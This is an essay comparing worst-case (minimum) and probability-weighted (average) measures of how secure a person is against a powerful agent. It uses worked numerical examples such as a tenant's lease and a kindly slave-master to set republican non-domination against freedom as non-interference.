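# Measuring security against a powerful agent: the worst case or the average

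## Two ways to score how secure an outcome is

An outcome is secure for a person to the extent that she can count on it. Often that depends on another agent who has the power to bring the outcome about or prevent it. A tenant's home depends on her landlord, a citizen's liberties on whoever holds office, and a company's files on the people trying to break into its network. There are two common ways to measure this kind of security. The average measure takes the chance of the outcome under each attitude the agent may have, weights it by how probable that attitude is, and adds up the results. The minimum measure is the lowest chance of the outcome under any of those attitudes.

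Worst-case and average scores often lead to the same choice. They differ when an outcome is very likely only because a powerful agent is probably well disposed, so choosing between them means deciding whether that good fortune counts as security. Political philosophers have long debated this question in terms of freedom. Game theorists reached it separately by studying how to play against an opponent who wants you to lose.

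### The parts and the two formulas

The outcome is whatever someone wants to rely on, stated precisely enough that it either happens or doesn't, for instance that the tenant is still in her flat a year from now. The arrangement is everything that stands between the agent and the outcome, including laws, locks, contracts and customs. The agent can be a person, a firm or a state.

A disposition (d) is what the agent would do in each situation open to it, given its aims and attitudes at the time. A landlord who would never evict anyone and one who would evict for a slightly higher rent have different dispositions, though they may behave identically for years if no higher offer comes along.

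Finally, q(d) is the chance of the outcome, under a given arrangement, if the agent has disposition d. It need not be 0 or 1, because plenty can happen that has nothing to do with the agent's will. Boilers explode, tenants lose their jobs, courts make mistakes, and q(d) includes all of that. If p(d) is the probability that the agent has disposition d, the two scores are:

average = the sum of p(d) × q(d) over all dispositions

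minimum = the smallest q(d) for any disposition in the set D

Calculating the average requires a probability for every disposition. The minimum can be found without probabilities, but someone has to decide which dispositions to include in the set D, and people disagree about that.

### A worked example

Suppose the landlord is benevolent with probability 0.95, indifferent with probability 0.04 and hostile with probability 0.01. (These figures, and those that follow, are only there for the arithmetic.)

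Under arrangement A, the tenant has no lease and the landlord can end the tenancy whenever he likes. A benevolent landlord would let her stay even if she fell behind with the rent, so her chance of keeping the flat is 0.99. An indifferent one might sell or find someone who pays more, so her chance falls to 0.80. A hostile one would evict her, so her chance is 0.

Under arrangement B, a court enforces a fixed lease. The landlord can no longer evict the tenant at will, but the lease ends automatically if she misses a payment, so a benevolent landlord can no longer overlook one. Her chances are 0.95 with a benevolent landlord, 0.94 with an indifferent one, and 0.90 with a hostile one, who will look for loopholes.

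| Landlord's disposition | Probability | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Indifferent | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Hostile | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Average measure** | | **0.9725** | **0.9491** |
| **Minimum measure** | | **0** | **0.90** |

The averages come from multiplying each chance by its probability:

A: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9405 + 0.0320 + 0 = 0.9725

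B: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9025 + 0.0376 + 0.0090 = 0.9491

So A is better on average and B has the better minimum. Over a thousand such tenancies, about 28 tenants would lose their flats under A and about 51 under B. Under A, the 28 include all ten tenants with hostile landlords. Under B's restraint, only one of those ten loses her flat, but 47 or 48 other tenants lose theirs even though their landlords would have been glad to keep them.

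Averaging does not always favour goodwill, though. Let h be the probability that the landlord is hostile, hold the indifferent type at 0.04, and take any extra hostility from the benevolent type, whose probability is then 0.96 − h. The averages become:

A: 0.99 × (0.96 − h) + 0.032 = 0.9824 − 0.99h

B: 0.95 × (0.96 − h) + 0.0376 + 0.90h = 0.9496 − 0.05h

The two averages are equal when 0.94h = 0.0328, so h is about 0.035, or 3.5%, and both averages are roughly 0.948. Each further percentage point in h lowers A's average by almost a full point and B's by a twentieth of a point. A tenant who goes by the average should therefore prefer A if she thinks 1% of landlords are hostile, and B if she thinks 4% are. Probably no one can judge a landlord she has just met that precisely.

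### What moves each score

The minimum does not depend on the probabilities p(d), so a hostile disposition in the set affects it just as much when it is rare as when it is common. If the chance of a hostile landlord fell from 1% to one in a million, A's average would rise to about 0.982, but its minimum would stay at 0. If half of all landlords were hostile, A's average would drop to about 0.487 and B's to about 0.925, but neither minimum would change.

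The worst-case score also ignores every chance above the minimum. An arrangement that gave the tenant chances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 would have the same minimum as A, though nobody would want to swap A for it. The average doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Under A, the tenant's chance is zero in one of the three cases, yet the average is the same as for a tenant with a chance of exactly 0.9725 under every kind of landlord.

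The average is a weighted mean of the values of q(d), so it can never be lower than the minimum. The two scores are equal when q(d) is the same for every disposition d, or when the agent is certain to have the worst disposition. The gap between them therefore measures how much of the tenant's security depends on the landlord's probable goodwill. Under A the gap is 0.9725, and all of the tenant's security depends on that goodwill. Under B the gap is 0.0491.

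This reading of the gap needs caution, because the gap shrinks as goodwill gets rarer. With half of landlords hostile, A's gap is only about 0.487, although each landlord has as much power over his tenant as before. A better measure of the power itself would be the highest chance minus the lowest, which is 0.99 for A and 0.05 for B whatever the probabilities are.

### The chance of a good and its robustness

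The example leaves unclear what the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 are probabilities of, since the landlord is presumably already one sort of person or another. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, treats a person's security in some good as her probability of enjoying it, and separates the objective probability, given the present state of the world, from her own estimate of it. He adds a third sense, the feeling of calm assurance, which may not match either. The objective probability depends on how the actual world might go from here.

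Robustness, unlike security, concerns whether the person would enjoy the good if the world were different now in certain respects. Herington's example is a rich man whose friends care for him only because he is rich. If he is very unlikely to lose his money, their care is secure but not robust, because they would not care for him today if he were poor. Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, prefers to define security as being bound to enjoy a good, with probability measuring how far a person falls short of that, but she makes the same distinction. A friend's support is robust if you would still have it if you were chronically ill, and secure if you will in fact go on having it. She also separates security from control, since people can be sure of good weather at the weekend without having any say in it.

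In the flat example, suppose the landlord is benevolent and will remain so. Then the tenant's objective security under A is 0.99, because a hostile landlord appears only in a changed version of the present, not in any possible future of the actual one. The 0.9725 is her own estimate, made without knowing what her landlord is like, and she can improve it by asking the previous tenant. But suppose instead that his disposition could change, for instance after a costly divorce. Then the 4% and the 1% are chances in the actual world's futures, 0.9725 is an objective probability, and asking around won't change it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so they are easy to confuse.

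The minimum is a strict way to score robustness. Herington speaks of the probability of enjoying a good across a relevant set of changes, which leaves open how to combine the results, and the minimum measure takes the lowest. It also varies only the agent's disposition. Everything else that might go wrong, including the exploding boiler, is included in q(d).

### Non-interference and non-domination

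Political philosophers disagree about what it takes to be free, but both camps start from the idea of interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by knowingly removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. Freedom as non-interference means that no such acts are actual or probable, while freedom as non-domination means that nobody has an uncontrolled power to commit them, even if they never use it. On the second view, as Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, others must be unable to interfere with you simply as they please. Philosophers call this view republican after the Roman republic, not after any political party.

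Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets him say whatever he likes at election time. The worker suffers no interference, yet he speaks by permission. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) makes the point with an image from Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of non-interference, who compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit agrees that all the doors must be open and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them.

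List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, draws the contrast in terms quite close to the two formulas. He treats a possible world as a combination of everybody's preferences. A person has contingent freedom if she can choose between two options in the world as it is, and robust freedom if she can do so in every relevant possible world. Robustness depends on which worlds count as relevant, not on how probable they are. If every q(d) is either 0 or 1, robust freedom in List's sense is a minimum of 1. He also considers a probabilistic substitute, which requires only that the worlds where the person can choose are highly probable. That amounts to a high average, and List thinks republicans would have trouble accepting it, because it makes unfavourable preferences unlikely without protecting anyone against them.

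List illustrates this with the tenant's choice on the scale of a country. In one state, an absolute ruler happens to like his subjects and gives them wide choices and ample resources, but they have no legal right to any of these. The other state is a constitutional republic under economic strain, where citizens have fewer choices but hold all of them by law. List says that republicans will prefer the second. Liberals who cared only about non-interference would have to prefer the first, though he points out that most liberals care about other things too and may well reject the dictatorship for those reasons.

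Non-domination matches the minimum measure closely but not exactly. In a passage that List quotes, Pettit asks for the conditional probabilities, q(d) in the formulas, to be relatively stable across the other party's possible preferences, and says they matter independently of how probable those preferences are. The minimum measure also ignores p(d). But stability is a weaker requirement than a high minimum, since a chance of 0.30 under every disposition is perfectly stable. Pettit also doesn't demand absolute protection. He thinks people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and that social norms or the prospect of ostracism will sometimes provide this security without any law. A minimum over every imaginable disposition would be a stricter standard than his.

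On the other side, Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, criticises the philosopher Ian Carter's measure of freedom, which uses the expected number of acts open to a person. Cote objects that it makes a slave with a kindly master as free as anyone else, provided the master is unlikely to interfere. He also objects to how the measure specifies the outcome. It discounts an option by the overall probability that someone will block it, when it should use the probability that someone would block it if the person tried to take it. For example, a worker may never criticise the government because he knows his employer would punish him. The chance that he is punished for it is then close to zero, even though the chance of punishment if he did speak may be close to one.

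Pettit, following Berlin, gives a related warning that if freedom required only that a person's preferred option be open, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. So when we measure how secure a freedom is, the outcome we score must be that every option is open, including those the person doesn't intend to choose. If the outcome covers fewer options, both the average and the minimum will overstate how free people are.

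### Three reasons for looking at the worst case

One reason to leave the probabilities out is that an adaptive attacker studies the defence and then chooses the most damaging action left open, rather than acting according to fixed odds. The probability of the worst case therefore depends on the arrangement itself, and is highest wherever the arrangement is weakest. An average weighted to reflect this would equal the minimum, so the argument is less an objection to averaging than a claim about which weights to use against an opponent. It doesn't apply to someone who may cause harm without intending to, such as an absent-minded landlord.

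Another reason to use the minimum is that the probabilities are unknown or disputed, which economists call ambiguity. Suppose the tenant knows only that the chance of a hostile landlord is between 0 and 10%, with the chance of an indifferent one still at 4%. Then A's average could be anything from 0.8834 to 0.9824, and B's anything from 0.9446 to 0.9496. The averages cross at 3.5%, which is inside her range, so she can't tell which arrangement is better on average, but she can still compare the two minimums. However, the minimum doesn't use the information that the chance of hostility is at most 10%. Better evidence about landlords would also weaken this reason, and could remove it.

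The republican reason is that dependence on another's will is bad in itself. It applies even if the landlord isn't plotting anything and the tenant knows for certain that the chance of hostility is 1%, or much less. She still lives in her home only with his permission, and a different arrangement would change that, but more evidence of his good character wouldn't. This is a claim about the relationship between people, not a general dislike of risk. Herington, who denies that a risk nobody knows about makes a life go worse if the harm never happens, reads Pettit this way, as valuing robust goods for the protection they give from the arbitrary will of others.

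## The case for averaging over what the agent may do

Defenders of averaging can agree that unused power matters, and that a tenant without a lease has reason to worry about her landlord even if he has never evicted anybody. But they claim that how much she should worry, and how much anyone should spend on protecting her, depends on how likely he is to evict her.

### Actual, possible and probable impediments

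The political theorist Robert Goodin and the philosopher Frank Jackson argued for this view in *Freedom from Fear* (2007). Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes their opening example, in which a household would like to paint its house white but a city ordinance forbids it. The answer they call actualist is that the city limits the household's freedom only when it actually interferes, such as by sending a constable. Goodin and Jackson think this is too late, since the threat was real well before the constable arrived. The possibilist answer is that any chance of a constable appearing is enough. They think this is too early, because the chance may be very remote. They settle on probabilism, which defines freedom as "the absence of any probable external impediments to action". On this view, people should find out how likely interference is before they fear it.

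The possibilist standard is close to requiring a minimum of 1, because an arrangement fails it if the agent would interfere under even one disposition. Probabilism is close to the average measure, as long as "probable" is a matter of degree. If it only meant "more likely than not", a household facing a 45% chance of arrest would count as fully free to paint, which seems wrong.

Ignoring the probabilities does the most damage when people must decide how to spend limited money on protection. Suppose a town of 10,000 households can afford only one of two safeguards. (The figures in this example and the ones below are invented.) Each year a household has a 5% chance of losing its savings to a dishonest broker, and a one in 100,000 chance of losing them to a corrupt tax official. Regulating the brokers would save about 500 households a year. Supervising the tax officials would save about one household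 every ten years. Whichever safeguard the town buys, someone could still take a household's savings if he chose to. The minimum is therefore 0 either way, so the town can't use it to choose between them.

Pettit replies to Goodin and Jackson that a low probability of interference does not reduce the power to interfere. A probabilist can accept that and still deny that every such power deserves the same precautions.

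### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

Maximin is the rule in decision theory of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. The economist John Harsanyi argued against it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He was responding to John Rawls, who had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose its institutions by how well the worst-off fared. Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Anyone who followed maximin would stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let such an unlikely event settle the decision.

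The same thing happens when the danger comes from an agent. Suppose a patient has a 0.30 chance of living through the year if she refuses an operation, and a 0.99 chance if a conscientious surgeon performs it. One surgeon in a million is a murderer who would kill her on the table. The operation then scores:

average = 0.999999 × 0.99 + 0.000001 × 0 ≈ 0.99

minimum = 0

Refusing the operation scores 0.30 on both measures, so a patient who chose by the minimum would refuse. If a million patients refused, about 300,000 would survive the year, compared with about 990,000 if they all had the operation.

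The usual reason for leaving murderous surgeons out of the set of dispositions considered is that they are so rare, which means the minimum depends partly on probabilities after all. The dependence is rather crude, because a disposition just probable enough to be included can determine the entire score, while a slightly less probable one has no effect. In an average, a small change in probability makes a small difference.

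Rawls instead answered that he meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices. This doesn't help much here, because a health ministry that decides for a million patients faces the same odds as each of them and can lose more lives by ignoring those odds.

Harsanyi's argument is weaker when the probabilities are in doubt, but very rough estimates are often enough to compare averages. The operation is better on average until h, the share of murderers among surgeons, reaches about 70%, where 0.99 × (1 − h) = 0.30. The patient therefore doesn't need to know whether the true share is one in a million or one in a hundred. The tenant has less room for error, because her averages cross at 3.5%.

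### Unused power without a minimum

Averaging has more difficulty with a case from Pettit, which Goldwater quotes, of a slave "cunning or fawning enough" to get away with doing whatever he likes. Hardly anyone interferes with him, so his average security, based on what is likely to happen, will be high, even though he has to grovel to his master to keep it high.

Defenders of freedom as non-interference have an answer that doesn't require taking a minimum. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) uses a strict definition: other people make you unfree to do something only by making it impossible. If a neighbour will open his garden door only to someone who signs over three years' salary, you are still free to go in. You are also still free if he opens it but threatens to kill you if you go through. Carter's reason is that threats and offers both work by changing which option a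 person prefers. An offer of $10,000 not to park in a certain space will usually influence a driver more than a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine took away her freedom to park, so would the offer, and few defenders of non-interference want to say that offers make anyone unfree.

This seems at first to make the servant's problem worse, because his master's threats don't remove any single option. But they do remove combinations of options. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures freedom over sets of actions that a person can perform together or one after another. The visitor can enter the garden or keep his salary, but not both. Similarly, Kramer says, a person under someone else's power can't disobey and also do something that the punishment would prevent.

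Suppose the master leaves his servant alone for the rest of the day with probability 0.95 if the servant flatters him in the morning, and 0.40 if the servant speaks frankly. Once alone, the servant can leave the house, read, or see a friend. He therefore has six possible plans, such as speaking frankly and then leaving the house. Each of the three that begin with flattery succeeds with probability 0.95, and each of the three that begin with frankness with probability 0.40, so the mean is 0.675. A neighbour has no master, and other people upset his plans one day in twenty whatever he says, so each of the six succeeds with probability 0.95 for him.

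Suppose the servant is prudent and flatters on 99 days out of 100. He suffers interference on about 5.6% of days (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.60), against 5% for the neighbour, so a simple count of interferences would make the two men look almost equally free. Their chances of being frank and still going out differ much more, and that gap widens over longer plans. If each day's chance is independent of the others, the servant can be frank for five days running and go out each day with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, while the neighbour can do so with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

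These figures are the servant's chances of success if he tries, which is what Cote wanted a measure of freedom to use. They don't depend on how often he tries. Kramer's definition also counts a person as unfree if other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, would prevent him, whether or not he tries.

If the master would leave the servant alone 95% of the time whatever he said, the servant and the neighbour get the same score, and someone who averages has to accept that. Goldwater reports that Carter and Kramer do accept that the slave's unfreedom is a contingent, empirical fact. In their view, people in another's power usually face a higher probability of constraint, but nothing in the concept of slavery guarantees it. Carter and Kramer likewise hold that a democracy is freer than a fascist state because of how the two are likely to treat people. Carter (2008), in *How are Power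 and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were disputing only what freedom means, and were not judging the policies that republicans recommend.

A perfectly reliable master is also hard to find. For a slave to score 0.95 on every combination, the master would have to stay calm when the slave insults him in front of guests, refuses to work, or tries to leave for good. The master might also die and leave the slave to a less patient heir. The average includes these possibilities, and in any realistic case they will lower it.

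### Goldwater's objection

Goldwater thinks Carter and Kramer concede too much. He agrees with them that freedom is non-interference, but says a slave cannot have a non-interfering master. A prisoner is unfree even when he sits still. If the walls interfered only when he pushed against them, he could free himself by not moving. Similarly, a law interferes with everyone it forbids to do something, not just those the police arrest. Otherwise people could become free to break a law by obeying it.

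Legal slavery consists largely of such prohibitions. The law may forbid a slave to get an education, denounce slavery in public or hide his children from the auctioneer. Goldwater says that a kind owner's permission doesn't make the slave free to do these things, any more than a Mafia boss's permission makes someone free to commit murder. An owner also can't avoid interfering altogether. If the slave asks to stop being a slave, the owner must either agree, which ends the slavery, or refuse, which is interference. So the slave is necessarily unfree, however unlikely his master is to become cruel.

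This is convincing about slavery as a legal institution, but it doesn't settle looser forms of dependence. No law forbids a tenant without a lease to stay in her flat, and as long as her landlord is benevolent, nothing stops her. Goldwater considers a similar case, an employee with full legal rights whose employer dominates him, and says that his own account could count the employee as either free or unfree. If the employee is unfree, whatever makes up the domination can count as a lasting interference. If he is free, that may be because he could leave without serious harm. The first verdict is the republican one with a different definition of interference. The second depends on how strong the obstacles to leaving are, which requires asking how likely they are to stop him.

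Unenforced laws raise a similar difficulty. Goldwater compares them to a cell wall with a hole in it, which doesn't confine a prisoner who can climb through. But the police enforce most laws only some of the time. If they stop 30% of the people who try to break a law, the other 70% succeed, and it is hard to say how free people are without using that figure.

Goldwater's argument may still leave room for the lucky slave. Goldwater says that guards who choose to let a prisoner go are no different, as far as his freedom is concerned, from guards who neglect to make the cell escape-proof. Suppose the authorities act only when an owner complains, and one owner never complains. His slave can leave, just as a prisoner can leave a cell that isn't escape-proof. Goldwater's argument shows that slavery involves much more interference than the usual story of the kindly master suggests, which lowers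 the slave's average a good deal, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities.

Goldwater's treatment of ordinary laws fits averaging well. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour interferes with anyone who wants to drive faster, but it also protects people from being hit by speeding cars, which would interfere with them far more. He concludes that a law can restrict freedom in one respect and increase it on balance. Someone who averages judges the tenant's fixed lease the same way, by weighing the evictions it prevents against those it causes.

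### Freedom as a probability of success

All of this needs probabilities, which writers on freedom often take as given. Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, points out that Carter does this in his measure of overall freedom, and tries to show where the probabilities could come from. He uses a game form, which consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a rule that fixes the outcome of every combination of actions. In his account, a person's freedom to do something is the probability that she succeeds, given that she tries. That probability depends on how inclined the others are to go along with her and on how much opposition the rule allows her to overcome.

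In Braham's example, one of four people needs the consent of at least two of the others. Say she wants to build a jetty and the others are her neighbours. If all three refuse, she can't build. But none of them individually prevents her, because if any one of them changed his mind, she would still be one consent short. So under a definition that requires a single person to stop her, nobody does. Braham's solution is to say that groups prevent her. In the published version, *Measuring specific freedom* (2006), Braham sums this up by saying that "negative freedom is membership of powerful coalitions."

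If each neighbour consents with probability p, independently of the others, her chance of getting at least two consents is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.8 that is 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896. Other rules give other results:

| Consents needed | Chance if p = 0.8 | Chance if p = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Any two of three | 0.896 | 0.500 | 0 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.125 | 0 |

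The minimum is 0 in every row, because all three neighbours might refuse. Yet a woman who needs one consent out of three is in a better position than one who needs all three. A standard way to protect someone is to spread a veto among several people so that none of them can block her alone, and here only the average reflects that protection. Some critics of republicanism go further and say that a large enough group could always gang up on anybody, so no one can be wholly secure.

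As with the servant, the score doesn't depend on how often she tries. If she wants a jetty only one year in ten and p is 0.5, under the two-consent rule she gets what she wants with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but her freedom to build one is still 0.5.

The game form also shows where dependence on one person matters. Suppose one neighbour employs the other two, and they always follow his lead. Her chance is then 0.8 whether she needs one, two or all three consents. This is worse than before if she needs one or two, but much better if she needs all three. In that case she is better off with one patron to please than with three independent neighbours, which many republicans would find hard to accept. Braham's method also still requires someone to estimate how willing each neighbour is, so it breaks the probability into parts without removing the uncertainty.

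### The price of resilience

Republicans want non-interference to be resilient, meaning it would survive changes in other people's attitudes. Brennan and Hamlin (2000), in *Republican Liberty and Resilience*, treat resilience as something like insurance. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between £101 for certain and an even chance of £2 or £200, because both are worth £101 on average. A risk-averse person prefers the certain sum and would accept somewhat less to avoid the gamble. Similarly, people who value resilience will give up some expected liberty to avoid even unlikely outcomes in which they have very little.

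Brennan and Hamlin don't reject this. They say that rationality neither requires nor forbids risk aversion about liberty, and that we can judge how much support the republican ideal deserves only after working out what it involves. Their analysis does give defenders of averaging a good question, which is how much expected liberty republicans are willing to give up.

In the flat example, the fixed lease raises the number of lost homes by about 23 per thousand tenancies, while nine of the ten tenants with hostile landlords keep theirs. Many people might accept that. If only one landlord in a million is hostile, with 4% indifferent as before, the average is about 0.9824 without the lease and 0.9496 with it. Over a million tenancies, about 32,800 more tenants lose their homes under the lease, and a single tenant gains a 90% chance of keeping hers. The two minimums are still 0 and 0.90, so someone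 who goes by the minimum must still choose the lease. Ordinary risk aversion has a limit, since even a cautious person turns down insurance that costs too much, but the minimum measure has none because it gives no weight to what happens to anyone outside the worst case.

The comparison with insurance may leave out the kind of bad outcome, which Brennan and Hamlin suggest could matter as well as its size. They also suggest that republicans might give extra weight to cases where a person escapes interference only because of somebody's preferences. This extra weight would reflect more than caution, but it would still reduce expected liberty.

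### Risks that nobody knows about

To examine whether exposure to risk harms people if nothing comes of it, Herington compares three women who have their hearts tested at thirty. Ava learns she has a defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect but is told she is healthy because of a laboratory mix-up. Carol really is healthy. All three live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident at forty. Ava and Bao each had a little under a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of surviving the defect for those ten years.

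Herington argues that Bao's life went as well as Carol's, because the risk changed neither what happened to Bao nor what she felt. Ava's life may have gone worse, because fear is unpleasant and it is hard to plan sensibly while expecting to die soon. He allows that anyone choosing among the three lives in advance should prefer Carol's, but says this is because Bao's expected loss is so large at that point, even though she turned out to lose nothing.

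One reply is that people want to be safe, so a hidden risk frustrates an actual desire. Herington doubts that satisfying a desire benefits someone who never finds out whether it has been satisfied. Some philosophers count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. But a fully informed Bao would know that her heart would last until the accident, and Herington sees no reason for her to care about the risk in that case.

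If he is right, exposure to risk can affect well-being through the harm that actually happens and through what people believe and feel about the risk. An average can include both. It can count harm in proportion to how often it occurs, and separately count fear and abandoned plans as losses, even when the fear is out of proportion to the danger. On this view, a landlord's power to evict his tenant wouldn't lower her well-being if she never knew about it and he never used it.

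But this claim is only about well-being. Herington chose a heart defect, a risk with no agent behind it, because he thinks examples like a neighbour keeping explosives in his basement confuse whether a risk makes your life worse with whether the person imposing it wrongs you. He finds it plausible that someone who imposes a risk on you wrongs you by disrespecting your standing as an equal, even if the risk never harms you. The tenant could then have a legitimate complaint about her landlord's power even though it hasn't made her life worse.

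## The case for the minimum: not living at another's mercy

Republicans think the tenant's complaint is about her freedom. They usually argue this with the starker example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. List compares three situations for a man, Henry, who has to choose between two options, x and y. In the first, Henry is a slave whose master ignores what he wants and chooses for him. In the second, he is a slave whose master treats him well and lets him choose. In the third, he is a citizen with constitutional rights, and nobody is in a position to stop him.

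Almost everyone agrees that an ill-treated slave is unfree and a citizen is free, but a well-treated slave is a harder case. He gets whichever option he picks, just as the citizen does, so anyone who looks only for actual interference has to call him free in this choice. Republican theorists say he is unfree, because his master could change his mind tomorrow. The eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price held that people under a master's power aren't free, however kindly he treats them.

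Readers who feel sure that Henry is unfree may be responding to the interference that slavery usually involves, rather than to the unused power that republicans want to isolate. Slavery usually comes with floggings and the sale of children, and as Goldwater pointed out, the law forbids a slave many things even if his owner forbids him nothing. Republicans therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on an example of slavery. Pettit gave one in *Freedom and Probability* (2008), his reply to Goodin and Jackson.

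### Pettit's table

Suppose A can choose x or y, and B has the power to block either. Pettit crosses A's possible choices with B's possible dispositions, which gives four cases:

| | B is friendly | B is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses x** | A gets x | B blocks x |
| **A chooses y** | A gets y | B blocks y |

If A actually chooses x and B is friendly, they are in the top left-hand cell. The dispute is about which other cells must also be clear of interference for A to count as free.

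To be free, A must be able to get y if she chooses it, even if she doesn't want it now. Otherwise she could free herself just by ceasing to want whatever B would block, and as Berlin pointed out, a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison.

Pettit then makes the same kind of argument about the columns. Suppose B starts out hostile, and A flatters him and gives way to him in arguments until he becomes friendly. If only B's actual disposition mattered, A would have liberated herself by ingratiation. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as liberating oneself by adaptation. He concludes that the hostile column counts too, so A is free only if she gets what she chooses in all four cases. In the table she doesn't, so she is unfree even if B is friendly now and likely to stay that way.

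### What adaptation and flattery change

Some invented numbers show how much A can achieve by either method. Suppose B is in a mood to block both options with probability 0.1, to block only y with probability 0.7, and to block neither with probability 0.2. He therefore blocks x with probability 0.1 and y with probability 0.8. If A picks x with probability 0.9, the chance that B interferes with her is:

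0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17

If A adapts by giving up on y and always picking x, the chance of interference falls to 0.10. If she flatters B instead, she might lower the chance that he blocks x to 0.01 and the chance that he blocks y to 0.02. She can then go on choosing as she did before, and the chance of interference is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.009 + 0.002 = 0.011

Or she could go to court instead of trying to change B's moods. Suppose the court defeats four out of five of his attempts to block her. He then succeeds in blocking x with probability 0.02 and y with probability 0.16, so the chance of interference is 0.018 + 0.016 = 0.034.

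| | Chance B blocks x if A picks it | Chance B blocks y if A picks it | Chance of interference | Minimum over B's moods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0 |
| A always picks x | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A flatters B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0 |
| A court protects A | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.80 |

The last column gives A's chance of getting what she picks when B is in his worst mood.

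Adapting hasn't made A freer, because if she tried for y, she would still have only a 0.2 chance of getting it. Defenders of averaging can agree, provided they score each option by A's chance of success if she tries, as Cote and Braham recommend. Only someone who just counted interferences would see an improvement.

Flattery is a bigger problem for those who average the chances. It has raised A's chance of getting x if she tries from 0.9 to 0.99, and her chance of getting y from 0.2 to 0.98, so they must conclude that she is now much freer. The minimum hasn't changed, because B would still block both in at least one mood.

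Kramer would answer that A has lost some combinations of options, because she can no longer be frank with B and also choose y. That is true as long as she has to keep flattering him. But if B simply likes her, and no amount of frankness would put him off, she has lost no combinations, and her average is high on every one of them.

Another answer is that ingratiation and adaptation aren't really parallel. When A stops wanting y, the obstacle to y remains, but when B softens, an obstacle disappears. If a prisoner charms a guard into unlocking his cell and walks out, he is no longer in prison, even though he got out by charm.

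A republican can reply that whether the prisoner is free depends on what power the guard has afterwards. Once the prisoner has crossed the border, the guard's opinion of him doesn't matter. If he can walk around the yard only for as long as the guard finds him amusing, he just has the guard's permission. Similarly, A might flatter B into signing a binding contract, and republicans would then count her as free even though she used flattery to get it. The contract changes what happens to her if B is hostile, while flattery alone only makes his hostility less likely.

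I think this reply is right about what republicans care about, but it weakens the argument from absurdity.

The idea that A can become freer by toadying seems absurd mainly to people who already believe that permission isn't freedom. Someone who thinks a friendly doorkeeper is as good as no doorkeeper can accept that A has become freer by undignified means. Pettit's argument is still a serious challenge to anyone who, like Berlin, denies that a person's freedom depends on what she happens to want, because they need to explain why it should depend on what someone else happens to want.

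The court's row shows a drawback of the republican answer. B interferes with A about three times as often under the court's protection as when she flatters him (0.034 against 0.011), yet republicans still say she is freer with the court.

### Bounded probabilism

Pettit calls his position bounded probabilism. Some possibilities affect freedom whatever their probability, and the rest count in proportion to it. The four cases in the table are of the first kind, so A can't ignore B's possible hostility just because it is unlikely. Pettit singles out these possibilities because of how we regard one another as persons.

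The minimum measure has nearly the same structure, since it weights everything by its probability except the agent's dispositions.

But bounded probabilism differs from a pure minimum. It holds that a possibility counts whatever its probability, which doesn't imply that only the worst one counts. Suppose one lease gives the tenant chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 with a benevolent, an indifferent and a hostile landlord, while another gives her 0.95, 0.55 and 0.50. Both have a minimum of 0.50. Someone who follows Pettit can prefer the first lease, which better protects her from the indifferent landlord, because her position under him matters in its own right.

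Pettit also concedes that when resources are limited, it makes sense to guard against the more likely interference first. So unlike someone who judges only by the minimum, he can tell the town with money for only one safeguard to regulate its brokers.

This concession could easily undermine the whole view. Suppose an ethics course would make brokers honest and save nearly as many households as regulation, at half the price. If likelihood decides how the town should spend its money, the course looks like the better choice. Yet the brokers could still take people's savings whenever they liked, and would hold back only because they had become more honest. To keep his position distinct, Pettit has to use probability only to decide which powers the town should curb first, not whether to curb a power or improve the character of those who hold it. He can do this consistently, but he then has to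 explain why probability matters so much for one decision and so little for the other.

### List's version with possible worlds

Pettit's table has two people in it. The possible worlds that List uses, which are combinations of everybody's preferences, extend the idea to a society of any size. A constitution, in his sense, is a mechanism that turns every such combination into a single ranking of the options, on which society acts. He then defines a condition for person i and options x and y:

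F(i, x, y) means that society ranks x above y if i prefers x to y, and ranks y above x if i prefers y to x.

Contingent freedom requires only F, while robust freedom requires □F(i, x, y), where the box means "in every relevant possible world".

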